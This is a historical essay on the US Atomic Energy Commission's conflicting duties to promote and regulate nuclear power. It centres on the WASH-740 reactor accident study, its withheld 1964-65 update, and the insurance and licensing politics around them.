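# The Atomic Energy Commission as promoter and regulator of nuclear power, and the reactor safety studies it withheld

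## The agency, its two duties and the reactors it licensed

From 1954 to January 1975 a single US agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), had a legal duty both to promote nuclear power and to regulate its safety. In 1965 it withheld an update of its own 1957 study of what a severe reactor accident could do, after the new estimates were far worse than the earlier ones. Congress split the AEC in two with a law of October 1974, giving licensing and safety to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the rest to the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA).

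### What Congress told the AEC to do

The AEC began as a weapons agency. *A History of the Atomic Energy Commission* dates its mandate to August 1, 1946, the day of the first Atomic Energy Act. In January 1947 it took over from the Manhattan Project, which had built the wartime bombs. In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the U.S. Congress made "the common defense and security" the paramount aim, above public welfare, free competition and world peace. Private firms could not own fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that sustain a chain reaction) or, except for research, the plants that made it. The AEC already had a modest power over safety, since it had to refuse material to any applicant who ignored its safety standards.

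No private nuclear power industry could grow under those rules, but by the early 1950s many people in government wanted one. Walker (2000), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1999*, attributes this more to the fear of falling behind Britain and the Soviet Union, and to a wish to show that the atom could do some good, than to a need for electricity. AEC commissioner Thomas Murray spoke in 1953 of a "nuclear power race."

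The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* opened reactor technology to private companies under AEC license. A single clause in its statement of purpose gave the AEC both duties. The agency was to encourage wide participation in peaceful atomic energy "to the maximum extent consistent with" national defense and the health and safety of the public. This made promotion the goal and safety a limit on it. Congress did not define how much risk was consistent with public health, so the AEC decided in its own rules how safe a reactor had to be, while also seeking to have more reactors built.

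A second provision had a similar effect. The Act had one kind of license for commercial reactors and another for reactors still proving their practical value, and for the second kind Congress told the AEC to impose only the "minimum amount" of regulation that would let it protect the public. Walker (1992) recounts in *Containing the Atom* that the AEC licensed power reactors as research facilities until Congress changed the law in December 1970, years after utilities had begun buying them as ordinary commercial plants. This allowed utilities to avoid an antitrust review. The duty to protect health applied under either license, so the safety standard was no lower on paper, but for sixteen years regulators worked under an instruction to require no more than they needed to protect the public.

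The AEC therefore had three jobs: to make and test nuclear weapons, to promote civilian nuclear power, and to regulate it. Regulation was a small part of its work. In 1969 the agency employed about 7,200 people directly, and its contractors employed about 125,000. The regulatory staff grew from 339 in 1964, about 5 percent of the AEC's direct workforce, to 540 in 1971, about 8 percent. Glenn Seaborg, the chemist who chaired the AEC through the 1960s, estimated in 1967 that the commissioners spent about a sixth of their time on regulation. The AEC's licensing rules did not apply to its own reactors.

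### Who answered to whom

Five commissioners headed the AEC. The President appointed them to five-year terms with the Senate's consent. They decided by majority vote, and the chairman spoke for the agency but had one vote like the others. A general manager under them ran day-to-day operations, including the Division of Reactor Development. That division's main task was to foster civilian nuclear power, and it also ran the AEC's research on reactor safety.

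The regulatory staff reviewed reactor applications and wrote the safety rules. Harold Price, a lawyer, led it from the start and saw his role as carrying out the commissioners' wishes promptly. Until 1961 he too reported to the general manager. The commissioners then had him report directly to them, and in 1963 his staff moved to a building eighteen miles from headquarters. The immediate cause of the move was a shortage of space, but Walker also reads it as a symbol of the AEC's effort to keep regulation apart from promotion. He adds that other offices found it convenient to have the regulators isolated, few in number and overworked.

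The promotional side of the agency influenced safety rules despite its distance from the regulatory staff. In the late 1960s the staff drafted criteria for building reactors in earthquake-prone areas, which prohibited any plant over an active fault. Milton Shaw, who headed the Division of Reactor Development, worried that the criteria would rule out many sites and raise utilities' costs. After long discussions with his division, the staff produced a new draft in January 1969 that dropped this prohibition. The new wording left the matter to judgment, though it still made such a site very unlikely. Industry representatives disliked even this version.

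The AEC got outside advice from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), fifteen experts who mostly held posts in universities and laboratories. The commissioners appointed them but could not dictate their conclusions. The ACRS owed much of its standing to a dispute in 1956, when a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor on Lake Erie, within thirty miles of Detroit and Toledo. The design was far less familiar than the usual water-cooled kind. The ACRS told the commissioners that it did not have enough information to be confident the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The commissioners granted a construction permit anyway. Congress responded in 1957 by requiring the ACRS to review every reactor application and the AEC to publish the committee's advice.

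Contractors did most of the AEC's technical work in laboratories that the agency owned. Union Carbide ran Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which served both military and civilian programs. Nine universities together ran Brookhaven, on Long Island, which worked only on peaceful uses. The AEC turned to Brookhaven for its accident studies, so the scientists who did the calculations depended on AEC money, although they were not AEC staff.

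The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of nine senators and nine representatives, oversaw the AEC. Both houses sent it every bill on atomic energy, and it could subpoena witnesses and documents. By the early 1960s it also authorized the AEC's whole budget. The 1954 Act required the AEC to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" of all its activities. Most federal agencies can seek support from one committee when another opposes them, but the AEC had only the Joint Committee.

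The congressional committee that oversaw the AEC mostly wanted it to do more to promote nuclear power. The committee did push for more openness about the Lake Erie reactor, but it usually complained that the AEC was too slow. In 1956 two of its members, Representative Chet Holifield and Senator Albert Gore, sponsored a bill to make the AEC build six nuclear plants itself, which the House narrowly defeated. In 1962 the committee pressed the White House to appoint its own staff director, James Ramey, as an AEC commissioner. Ramey took more interest in regulation than any of his colleagues, but one industry official still called him the industry's best friend on the Commission.

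### How a reactor got its license

The AEC licensed a plant in two steps, issuing a construction permit first and an operating license once the plant was built. A utility began the process by submitting a preliminary report on hazards. The regulatory staff reviewed the site, design and safety systems, and the ACRS conducted its own review. To get a construction permit, the applicant had to provide only "reasonable assurance" that the plant could be built and run without undue risk, not a finished safety design. Construction could therefore begin while safety questions remained open. AEC officials knew this choice was debatable but saw no other way for the industry to grow quickly.

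Every construction permit then required a public hearing. From 1962 a three-member board that included two technical experts conducted the hearing, partly to put some distance between licensing decisions and the AEC's other programs. The staff and the utility settled their differences beforehand, and no applicant went to a hearing with the staff opposed. The board therefore heard only the case for the permit unless a member of the public intervened. The commissioners could review the board's decision.

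Even so, the industry found the process slow and unpredictable. A review panel that the AEC appointed in 1965, most of whose members worked for or advised utilities and reactor manufacturers, wanted the AEC to issue construction permits in about six months instead of at least a year. Utilities then bought twenty reactors in 1966 and thirty-one in 1967, and they were choosing much bigger ones. Oyster Creek in New Jersey, ordered in 1963 and rated at 515 megawatts of electricity, began commercial operation in 1969. In those six years the AEC issued thirty-eight construction permits for larger plants, most of them between 800 and 1,100 megawatts. Designers were scaling up from small reactors to large ones before they had much experience of running either, and this worried even the Joint Committee.

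### Why a reactor needs cooling after it shuts down

A reactor's size matters because radioactive material builds up in its fuel. The reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms, and water flowing past the fuel carries the heat away to make steam. The fragments are atoms of lighter elements, many of them intensely radioactive, and they accumulate in the fuel as the reactor runs. Engineers call the total the fission product inventory, and a more powerful reactor has a correspondingly larger one. The threat to people outside the plant comes from this material, not from a nuclear explosion.

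Operators can stop the chain reaction within seconds by inserting control rods, which absorb the neutrons that sustain it, but they cannot stop the fission products from decaying and giving off heat. Just after shutdown this decay heat is several percent of the reactor's full power, and a few hours later it is still around 1 percent. A plant that delivers 1,000 megawatts of electricity produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat, so 1 percent is about 30 megawatts, released in a core only a few meters across. Without water to carry that heat away, the fuel can get hot enough to melt and release its fission products.

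Designers worried most about the loss-of-coolant accident, in which a large pipe breaks and the water drains from the core. The emergency core cooling system is meant to spray or flood the core with fresh water to keep the fuel from melting. Containment, a sealed structure around the reactor, is designed to hold the radioactivity if the fuel fails anyway. Any estimate of the harm to the public therefore depends heavily on whether one assumes that these safeguards work.

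### Insurance for an accident nobody could rule out

Manufacturers and utilities thought a disaster very unlikely, but they would not rule one out. Francis McCune, who ran General Electric's atomic products business, told the Joint Committee in 1954 that accidents were possible however careful anyone was. He had also warned that industrial use of atomic energy would need government insurance. One accident might cause more damage than private insurers could pay for, and a company that might have to cover the difference had good reason not to build.

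Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act. Private insurers offered up to $60 million of cover per plant, more than they had ever offered for any other hazard, and the government added $500 million. The $500 million had no actuarial basis. Ramey, then still on the Joint Committee's staff, suggested it as a compromise between the AEC and industry, which favored unlimited cover, and members of Congress who refused to make an open-ended commitment. Plant owners paid an annual fee. If damages exceeded $560 million, victims would have to ask Congress for more. They also had to win their claims under state law, which could mean proving negligence. In 1966 Congress amended the Act so that plant owners could no longer use a lack of negligence, or certain other defenses, against claims after a serious accident.

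Under the Act, the AEC could not offer the cover to reactors licensed after August 1, 1967. The utility building Oyster Creek did not expect the plant to be ready to operate until 1968, so in 1963 it asked whether a construction permit issued before the deadline would be enough to qualify. Congress amended the law in 1964 to confirm that it would. The coal industry, which was losing business to reactors, used the occasion to ask why taxpayers had to insure nuclear plants if they were as safe as the AEC claimed.

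Even if a reactor accident was very improbable, it could be ruinous enough to justify government insurance. But anyone making that argument had to say how ruinous, and a large number would help the case for insurance while damaging the case for reactors. The AEC faced this problem when it agreed to update its 1957 accident study. In 1965, Congress extended the Price-Anderson Act for ten years. Private insurers raised their share of the coverage by only $14 million, and the government's share was to fall by the same amount.

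### Three ways to keep a finding back

Classification was the AEC's most formal way to withhold a finding. In the 1954 Act, Congress defined "Restricted Data" to cover both weapons design and the use of nuclear material to produce energy, a definition broad enough to include civilian reactors. Such data stayed secret until the AEC released it. An employee or contractor who knowingly passed it to an unauthorized person faced a fine, and the maximum penalty for disclosure meant to injure the United States was death. Yet Congress also directed the AEC to encourage the "free interchange of ideas and criticism" about atomic energy, so secrecy was supposed to require a defense-related reason.

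An agency can also withhold a study by never finishing it. Officials can truthfully say that no report exists, even when the calculations are done and the chapters drafted. This requires no statute or signed order. The last method is to give overseers a summary that is accurate in general terms but omits the numbers. This is hard to reconcile with a duty to keep a committee fully informed, because the committee learns the direction of a result but not its size.

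In Walker's account, the AEC used both of these informal methods on the 1964-65 update, treating the drafts as incomplete and sending the Joint Committee a two-page letter with no damage estimates. The update stayed out of public view because the commissioners chose not to release it. Classification plays no part in his account, and AEC officials had shown drafts to an industry committee while they were deciding what to do.

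## How WASH-740 and its update calculated the damage from an accident

Before Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, the Joint Committee asked the AEC how likely a major reactor accident was and how much harm it could do. Brookhaven did the study, which the AEC issued in March 1957 as *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*. It soon became known by its AEC label, WASH-740. The scientists assumed a typical reactor that produced 500 megawatts of heat, enough for 100 to 200 megawatts of electricity. They estimated that in the worst case an accident could kill 3,400 people outside the plant, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion in property damage. For the withheld update of 1964-65, Brookhaven repeated the study with a reactor about six times as powerful.

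WASH-740 and its update used the same steps. The scientists estimated how much radioactive material was in the core and how much of it would escape. They then calculated how it would spread downwind, how much of it people and land would receive, and the resulting deaths, injuries and financial losses. Each step used the result of the one before, so a pessimistic assumption at the start carried through to the final estimates.

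### What is in the core, and how much of it gets out

Scientists of the time measured radioactive material in curies, each equal to 37 billion atomic decays per second. The Brookhaven group published its criteria for harm separately, in the conference paper *Exposure Criteria for Estimating the Consequences of a Catastrophe in a Nuclear Plant* (1958), which assumed that the reactor had been running for six months before the accident. A textbook approximation puts the fission product inventory of that reactor at about 450 million curies one day after shutdown. The same approximation gives about 2.7 billion curies for a reactor of 3,000 thermal megawatts, about the size assumed in the update. The time of measurement matters because many fission products decay within hours, and Brookhaven stated its amounts as of 24 hours after the accident.

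How much of each fission product escapes from melted fuel depends largely on its chemistry. Xenon and krypton are gases that react with almost nothing, so they escape readily. Iodine evaporates easily. Many others are solids that tend to stay in the fuel or settle on nearby surfaces.

Brookhaven considered three cases in 1957. Its conference paper describes one release in which a large fraction of all the fission products escaped and another in which only the volatile ones did. At the start of the project, Brookhaven had also planned for a case in which the building stayed sealed and nothing escaped. According to the NRC training text *Reactor Safety Course (R-800)*, the worst case assumed that the core melted and half of its fission products reached the open air.

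WASH-740's worst case assumed that half of all the fission products in the core escaped directly into the atmosphere, a far larger release than the AEC soon required its own applicants to consider. Under guidance from 1962, a utility choosing a reactor site had to assume that a melted core released all of its noble gases (such as xenon and krypton), half of its halogens (such as iodine) and 1 percent of its solids into the containment. The utility could assume that the containment stayed intact and leaked only at its design rate.

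### How weather spreads the release

Wind carries the escaped material away as a cloud that widens and thins as it travels. The exposure of someone in its path depends on how concentrated the cloud is and how long it takes to pass. Brookhaven multiplied the two and expressed exposure in curie-seconds per cubic meter. A person who stands for 400 seconds in air containing one curie per cubic meter receives an exposure of 400, the same as someone who stands for 4,000 seconds in air with a tenth of that concentration.

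Engineers now usually estimate this exposure with the Gaussian plume formula. Meteorologists of the 1950s had earlier formulas of the same general kind. For a release at ground level, the exposure directly downwind is

X = Q / (π × u × σy × σz)

where X is the exposure, Q is the amount released in curies, u is the wind speed in meters per second, and σy and σz are measures in meters of how far the cloud has spread sideways and upward. Both of these grow with distance from the plant, so exposure falls with distance. How quickly they grow depends on the weather. Sunshine heats the ground and stirs the air, which dilutes the cloud. On a clear, still night the air near the ground hardly mixes, and the cloud stays narrow and concentrated for a long way.

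A rough example shows how much the weather matters. If half of a 450-million-curie inventory escaped and 400 curie-seconds per cubic meter were a fatal exposure, then with the cloud spreads engineers commonly use today, the fatal zone would extend about two kilometers downwind on a sunny afternoon with a light breeze, about five kilometers on a breezy, overcast day, and several tens of kilometers on a calm, clear night. This estimate leaves out some effects. For example, heat from the accident could lift the cloud over the people nearest the plant, and some of the material would fall out on the way.

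Rain washes radioactive particles out of the air, so people farther downwind breathe in less of the material, but the ground where the rain falls receives more. The weather that would cause the most deaths may therefore not be the weather that would contaminate the most land, and an analyst has to work out the two worst cases separately.

### From exposure to deaths, injuries and dollars

A radioactive cloud harms people in several ways at once. Gamma and beta rays from the cloud strike the whole body, inhaled particles irradiate the lungs, and some substances collect in particular organs. *Exposure Criteria for Evaluating the Public Consequences of Catastrophic Accidents in Large Nuclear Plants* (1958), a condensed account in the journal *Health Physics*, describes how the Brookhaven scientists combined these exposures. For each route of exposure, they compared the dose from one curie-second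 per cubic meter with an acceptable emergency dose, which put the routes on a common scale. They then set thresholds for four categories of personal injury.

| Expected effect on a person | Exposure if a large share of all fission products escapes | Exposure if only volatile products escape |
|---|---|---|
| Probably fatal | above 400 | above 350 |
| Illness likely | 90 to 400 | 80 to 350 |
| Illness unlikely, but some expense to confirm there was no harm | 10 to 90 | 10 to 80 |
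| No illness or expense | below 10 | below 10 |

*Exposures in curie-seconds per cubic meter, based on the cloud's radioactivity 24 hours after the accident.*

The next step was to count the people living inside each zone. Killing a person takes more than four times as much exposure as making one ill, so the zone of illness extends much farther from the plant than the zone of death. This helps explain why WASH-740's worst case had almost thirteen injuries for every death.

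Separate thresholds applied to land contamination, measured in curies per square meter. After a release of all kinds of fission products, people would have to leave any area with more than 0.01. Between 0.001 and 0.01, the authorities would have to restrict outdoor work and the use of the land. Between 0.0001 and 0.001, farmers might have to destroy some crops and accept temporary limits on agriculture. Below that, no restrictions would be necessary. If only volatile products escaped, each threshold was ten times higher.

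The scientists called their estimates of the effects on land use "necessarily rather crude." This makes the $7 billion figure uncertain, because property damage depends on how much land people have to abandon or stop farming, and for how long. Two analysts could agree on where the material fell and still disagree widely about the cost. Even so, $7 billion was more than twelve times the $560 million available under Price-Anderson.

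### What the update changed

Walker reports that when the AEC began the update in the summer of 1964, some members of its steering committee for the project expected better results than in 1957. Engineers had learned a good deal about reactors since then, and newer plants had better containment and more engineered safety features, such as emergency cooling, which limit the damage from an accident. But reactors were also getting larger, which could make the results worse. Three commercial plants already exceeded the 500 thermal megawatts assumed in 1957, and utilities were building or planning much bigger ones.

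Kenneth Downes, the mechanical engineer who had directed the 1957 study for Brookhaven, led a group of ten scientists on the update. They decided not to count the benefit of engineered safety features. Downes saw his task as calculating the worst accident imaginable, which he defined as "the most pessimistic ... that cannot be shown false." He warned the steering committee that applying this definition to larger reactors would produce "very horrible results."

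Downes described the model at a meeting on December 16, 1964. In it, a reactor of 1,000 electrical megawatts loses its cooling, and the core melts and drops to the bottom of the pressure vessel, the thick steel tank that holds it. Within three hours the temperature there passes 800 degrees Celsius. The engineered safeguards do not work, and the containment has a large hole in it. Downes said an accident under those conditions could spread radioactivity over an area the size of Pennsylvania, about 119,000 square kilometers.

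In estimates they planned to publish separately, the scientists put the area with significant contamination at 10,000 to 100,000 square kilometers and the damage at $17 billion. The upper end of the range is physically plausible, because spreading 0.001 curies over every square meter of 100,000 square kilometers takes 100 million curies, less than 4 percent of the material in a reactor of that size. The contaminated area was therefore limited by how much material escaped and where the weather carried it, rather than by how much the core held.

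The estimate of up to 45,000 deaths comes from early in the project. Brookhaven soon decided to leave out all figures for deaths and injuries because they were very uncertain and would cause a strong emotional reaction. The number is therefore an abandoned working estimate and carries less weight than the 3,400 deaths published in 1957. The update used more sophisticated computer analysis of how fission products leave the fuel and disperse in the air, but in Walker's judgment this did not substantially change the 1957 findings. Most of the difference between the two studies' results came from the larger reactor assumed in the update.

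### "Forty to one hundred times worse"

At the December meeting the Brookhaven experts said the worst consequences would be forty to one hundred times greater than those in WASH-740. The surviving figures show a much smaller increase.

| | WASH-740 (1957) | Update (1964-65) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat output of the reactor | 500 megawatts | about 3,000 megawatts | about 6 |
| Deaths | up to 3,400 | up to 45,000 | about 13 |
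| Property damage | $7 billion | $17 billion | about 2.4 |

The ratio for deaths is roughly what one would expect from the physics. If six times as much material escapes, the cloud stays dangerous over a longer distance and is also wider by the time it gets there. Under the plume formula, the area where exposure exceeds any given level grows by about six to eleven times, depending on the weather. A moderate difference in where people live, or in the share of the core that escapes, could account for the rest of the increase in deaths.

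The same reasoning does not produce a factor of forty. Even if the update assumed the release of the entire inventory, where WASH-740 had assumed half, twelve times as much material would escape, and the dangerous area would grow by about twelve to thirty times. The Brookhaven experts may have meant some other measure, such as the area of lightly contaminated land, but Walker reports their statement without saying what it measured.

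The increase in cost, by contrast, is oddly small. Damage of $17 billion is only 2.4 times the earlier figure, although the reactor was six times as powerful and the contaminated area could have been expected to grow at least as fast. A change in how the scientists valued land, or in how much contamination they thought people could live with, would have this effect. Estimated deaths rose about thirteenfold and estimated costs somewhat more than doubled, so "forty to one hundred times" is not a safe summary of the update's findings.

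### How likely was it?

The Joint Committee had also asked how likely an accident was. In WASH-740 the scientists agreed that a catastrophe was very improbable, but they had too little operating experience to calculate how improbable. Their best guess was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per year for each reactor. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) gives the figure as about one in a million and traces it to a poll of experts. The AEC conceded that "no one knows now or will ever know the exact magnitude" of the probability.

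A range that wide leaves the risk almost undefined. If every catastrophe killed 3,400 people, a single reactor would cause an average of one death every 29 years at a probability of one in 100,000 a year, and one every 294,000 years at one in a billion. The update's larger reactor raised the estimated deaths about thirteenfold, far less than the 10,000-fold spread in the experts' guesses about probability.

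In 1950, seven years before WASH-740, the AEC's committee on reactor safeguards said that it would worry less about the government's plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington state, if someone could show that the chance of a disaster was one in a million. General Electric, which ran Hanford for the AEC, tried to estimate that chance but had too little operating experience and computing power.

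Brookhaven declined to estimate probabilities for the update. Clifford Beck, the physicist who chaired the AEC's steering committee, turned to the Planning Research Corporation, a firm that was developing ways to judge probability for other AEC projects. The firm's analysts had data on various kinds of reactors in the United States, covering 1,500 reactor-years of operation (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). They concluded with 95 percent confidence that the probability of a catastrophe was at most one in 500 per reactor-year.

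Walker does not give the firm's formula, but a standard statistical argument produces exactly this number. Let p be the chance of a catastrophe in one reactor-year. The chance of getting through 1,500 reactor-years without one is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 1,500 times, which is very close to e^(−1500p). If p were large, such a clean record would be a surprising piece of luck. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would happen only 5 percent of the time:

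e^(−1500p) = 0.05, so 1500p ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/1500 = 1/500.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The match makes it very likely that the analysts applied this method, or an equivalent one, to a record with no catastrophes. If the record had included one, the same method would have given a bound of about one in 316.

The result is an upper limit and gives little indication of the real probability. 1,500 reactor-years would pass without a catastrophe 86 percent of the time if the true chance were one in 10,000 per reactor-year, and nearly always if it were one in a billion. The record could therefore rule out a chance much higher than one in 500, but it could hardly distinguish between the numbers the experts were arguing about. Showing with the same confidence that the chance was below one in 100,000 would take 300,000 accident-free reactor-years. Showing that it was below one in a billion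 would take three billion, which a fleet of 1,000 reactors would need three million years to accumulate.

It was also unclear whether the record applied to the reactors in the update. The record covered various types of plants, and nobody had yet run a 1,000-megawatt one. Long experience with small reactors is useful evidence about large ones only if both fail in similar ways and about as often.

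The analysts believed the true chance was smaller than one in 500 and said there would be "serious reservations" about reactor safety if it were that high. Wellock points out that, at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 reactors could have two major accidents every year.

He also describes another estimate, which combined judgment, failure data and diagrams of how a plant's systems fit together. It put the chance of a major accident between one in 100 million and one in ten quadrillion per reactor-year. Multiplying probabilities easily produces numbers this small. If an accident requires four safety systems to fail, and each has an independent one in 10,000 chance of failing, the combined chance is one in ten quadrillion. But a single fire or a shared manufacturing defect can disable several systems together, which may make the true chance many thousands of times higher. The AEC's regulatory staff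 considered the estimates useless, and the agency did not seriously try to estimate the chance of an accident again until the 1970s.

Beck nevertheless used figures of this kind in his draft chapter on probability. He wrote that experts put the chance of a disaster perhaps as low as one in a billion. He also noted that hundreds of minor incidents had occurred at plants over the previous seven years. Several involved cracks or corrosion in pressure vessels, control rods, pipes and valves that could have led to serious accidents. He still concluded that a disaster was exceedingly unlikely, but did not claim it was impossible.

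### Were the assumptions unreal?

Many people in the AEC and the nuclear industry thought Brookhaven's worst case was too far from reality to be useful. AEC officials told Downes's group there was no point in a new report that ignored probability and the safety features of newer plants. William Cottrell, who coordinated nuclear safety research at Oak Ridge, complained that Brookhaven had left out his laboratory's experiments on how fission products escape from a reactor. He thought including them would greatly reduce the estimated damage. Harold Vann, who chaired an industry committee on reactor safety that reviewed the drafts, asked what purpose a report could serve if its assumptions made the results "meaningless."

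These complaints rest on a good argument. The worst case occurs only if the core melts, the safeguards fail, the containment has a large hole, and the weather carries a concentrated cloud toward many people. Suppose that after a meltdown there is a one in ten chance of a large hole in the containment and, separately, a one in ten chance of very bad weather. Then only one meltdown in a hundred would come close to the worst case. Someone who reads "45,000 deaths" as the likely result of a meltdown would be badly misled.

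But this argument also assumes that the factors are independent. The weather doesn't depend on the state of the reactor, but the state of the containment may. Engineers already knew that if the pressure vessel broke apart, it could both leave the core to melt and damage the building around it. According to the NRC course, they did not consider such an event credible. That was a judgment, and nobody had the data to calculate the probability.

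Brookhaven replied that its critics had not shown the assumptions to be false. When AEC officials pointed to recent experiments and technical improvements, Downes answered that these were unproven, too small to matter or potentially defective. He had a strong case on emergency cooling. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Proving the Principle*, a history of the site where the AEC did much of its reactor testing, nobody had tested what happens when a large reactor loses its coolant. Manufacturers were proposing backup cooling systems but had no proof that they would work. In 1963 the contractor at the Idaho site had begun a $19.4 million program to build a 50-megawatt reactor for such tests, but the results were still years away.

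Brookhaven had a weaker case on how much material would escape. There had been experiments on this question, but the two laboratories disagreed about what the results meant. Cottrell thought they mattered a great deal, while Downes told the December meeting that he knew of no data, including the recent results, that substantially reduced the potential consequences. Later opinion is closer to Cottrell's, at least about the first study. The NRC course describes the assumptions behind WASH-740, including the release of half the core's fission products, as "extremely pessimistic." The AEC's 1962 guidance for choosing sites had already supported that view.

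Part of the disagreement came from Brookhaven's rule of assuming the worst conditions that nobody could disprove. Under this rule, the less anyone knows, the higher the damage estimate. This is a reasonable way to find an upper limit, which Congress needed to decide how much insurance might be necessary, but it is a poor way to decide whether to build a reactor, because that decision also depends on how likely an accident is.

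Stanley Szawlewicz, a research official in the AEC's Division of Reactor Development, proposed a different rule. He wanted the study to cover "reasonable accidents that are still considered incredible by most standards." The AEC already did something similar when it judged reactor sites. It asked applicants to plan for a severe accident that experts considered credible, and to disregard worse ones. But separating reasonable accidents from unreasonable ones requires a judgment about probability, and the Planning Research Corporation would soon show how little anyone could say about that. The steering committee never seriously considered the proposal, which would also have made the update hard to compare with WASH-740.

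The assumed hole in the containment mattered most to the result. If the containment worked as designed, almost no radioactivity would reach the public, however badly the core melted. Until 1966 the AEC treated the containment building as an independent barrier that should survive a meltdown. That year, while the AEC was reviewing plans for new, larger reactors at Dresden in Illinois and Indian Point in New York, its experts recognized that the melted core of such a reactor might burn through the pressure vessel and breach the containment as well. Wellock recounts that Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge, later wrote that after this the nuclear community could argue only that the damage described in WASH-740 was extremely improbable, no longer that it was impossible.

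## How the update was drafted, withheld and disclosed

The AEC agreed to update WASH-740 because of a question at a congressional hearing in 1964. The Joint Committee was considering the amendment to confirm insurance coverage for Oyster Creek, and the coal industry was using the occasion to attack nuclear power. Walker traces this attack to the National Coal Policy Conference, which coal producers, railroads, mining equipment makers, electric utilities and the United Mine Workers had formed in 1959. In early 1963 the conference began a campaign against the AEC's civilian power program, which it saw as a needless subsidy to a competitor. In March 1964 John Saylor, a congressman from the coalfields of western Pennsylvania, introduced a bill to deny coverage to any plant without an operating license by August 1967.

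Representative Chet Holifield of the Joint Committee thought Saylor's bill would break a promise to the industry, but he had opposed the original Price-Anderson Act and still had some doubts about it. He asked Ramey, by then an AEC commissioner, whether the country still needed the program, and he urged the AEC to study whether Congress should extend it. Then he asked, "quite casually" in Walker's description, whether the AEC would update the Brookhaven study before it sought an extension, and Ramey said yes. Wellock calls the request a major mistake.

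The AEC organized the update the way it had organized WASH-740. Its regulatory staff was responsible for the report. Brookhaven, an outside laboratory, would do the technical work and write a "semi-final draft," and an AEC steering committee would then help write the final version.

Clifford Beck, the AEC's deputy director of regulation, ran the project. He had chaired the steering committee for WASH-740 and was the most senior regulator with the technical training for the job. He had worked on uranium enrichment for the Manhattan Project. Later, as head of the physics department at North Carolina State College, he persuaded the AEC to license the first research reactor at an American university. He joined the regulatory staff in 1955, and Harold Price usually deferred to him on technical questions.

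In July 1964 Brookhaven promised to try to finish within three months. Beck's steering committee, ten people drawn mostly from the AEC's divisions, first met on August 5. Members wanted the report to be as objective as possible. Before they knew what Brookhaven would find, they also worried that the public might not accept nuclear energy if the report was too pessimistic, and that the report might look like a whitewash if it was too optimistic.

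The early estimates from Kenneth Downes's group at Brookhaven were far worse than those of 1957. A Brookhaven scientist told the committee that the numbers looked bad unless someone could show the assumptions were impossible. AEC officials kept looking for ways to improve the numbers. David Okrent, who represented the ACRS on the committee, complained that his colleagues were unhappy with the results and secretly hoped some other group would supply optimistic probabilities. Beck agreed that they could not ignore results just for being unpleasant.

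### Trouble from a high number or a low one

Stanley Szawlewicz, the research official who wanted to study "reasonable accidents" instead of the worst case, told colleagues in the Division of Reactor Development that opponents of new reactors, including the coal lobby, would ignore anything the AEC said about how unlikely the worst case was. William Cottrell of Oak Ridge had technical objections to Brookhaven's work, but also warned Downes that people would misinterpret the study and that it would hold back the benefits of nuclear science.

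Officials from Szawlewicz's division and safety experts from Oak Ridge and the Idaho test site informally agreed to try to persuade the steering committee to move the assumptions in a more "reasonable direction," and to look for data that might make Brookhaven's estimates less severe. Neither approach worked, but because they were looking only for data that would lower the estimates, the search could have biased the study even if every result it found was correct.

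Utilities had recently met strong local opposition to reactors they wanted to build at Ravenswood in New York City and at Bodega Bay and Malibu in California. Opponents of those plants had rarely mentioned WASH-740. AEC officials feared that a new study with much larger numbers would give opponents of future plants a far stronger argument.

A reassuring study would have caused a different problem. If Brookhaven assumed that emergency cooling and containment worked as designed, the estimated damage outside the plant would probably be so small that Congress might see no need for government insurance. The coal lobby could therefore cite a high estimate as proof that reactors were dangerous, or a low one as proof that Price-Anderson was an unnecessary subsidy.

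At the meeting of December 16, 1964, Beck said that Congress would probably extend the Price-Anderson insurance if the AEC reported that it had no reason to lower the 1957 damage estimates. The AEC could then make its case without giving a new figure. He promised to push ahead with work on accident probabilities, to set against the damage estimates, but he expected the results to be too imprecise to help much.

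He then proposed that Brookhaven write two reports. The first would be a summary of fifteen to twenty pages that described the conclusions in words and made clear that the consequences were worse than WASH-740 had indicated, but not by how much. The second would follow several months later with the data and calculations, and would not relate them to liability. Beck denied that he wanted to hide anything, since the AEC would make both reports public. Some AEC and Brookhaven staff seemed uneasy about the plan but agreed to pursue it.

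If the AEC had carried out this plan, anyone could eventually have obtained the figures. But Congress had asked for the study to help it decide about insurance, and the plan would have removed the estimated cost of an accident from the document it was going to use.

### From two reports to a two-page letter

Brookhaven finished its draft on consequences in late January 1965. The scientists listed their assumptions and described how a catastrophe could happen, but left out their estimate of $17 billion in damage, which they were saving for the second report. They wrote only that they had no reason to expect less damage than WASH-740 had estimated, and that "conceivably the damages could be substantially greater." Walker considers this summary so understated that it was misleading.

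Beck sent the drafts on consequences and probability to a committee of the Atomic Industrial Forum, the nuclear industry's trade association. Officials at Brookhaven and the AEC, particularly in the Division of Reactor Development, hoped that industry experts would know of something that would soften the findings. Beck asked the committee whether the drafts left out any important data. He also asked whether the AEC should publish the results in detail or in brief summary statements, which meant consulting companies that built and bought reactors on how much the public should learn about the dangers.

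The committee met with Beck and Downes in January. Its chairman, Harold Vann, asked whether the findings meant that nobody should build more reactors. Downes said no. His group thought the findings showed that "complete reliance must be placed on engineered safeguards." The committee suggested reducing the study to a few phrases, to the effect that an accident in which all the safety features failed would be "considerably worse" than the one in WASH-740. Beck did not think this was possible, because too many people knew that Brookhaven had done a long, detailed study.

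Vann wrote to Beck soon afterward, proposing instead that the ACRS, the regulatory staff or the AEC's safety contractors reassess the drafts. In the meantime the AEC could send the Joint Committee a short statement that the update was not yet complete, and perhaps add that the consequences "appear to be somewhat greater." Another review was technically reasonable, since Cottrell and others disputed Brookhaven's assumptions. But it would also have kept the study unfinished while Congress decided on Price-Anderson. In February many people at a meeting of the American Nuclear Society, a professional association, wanted the AEC to abandon the study. They argued that people usually quoted WASH-740 out of context and that this had done great harm.

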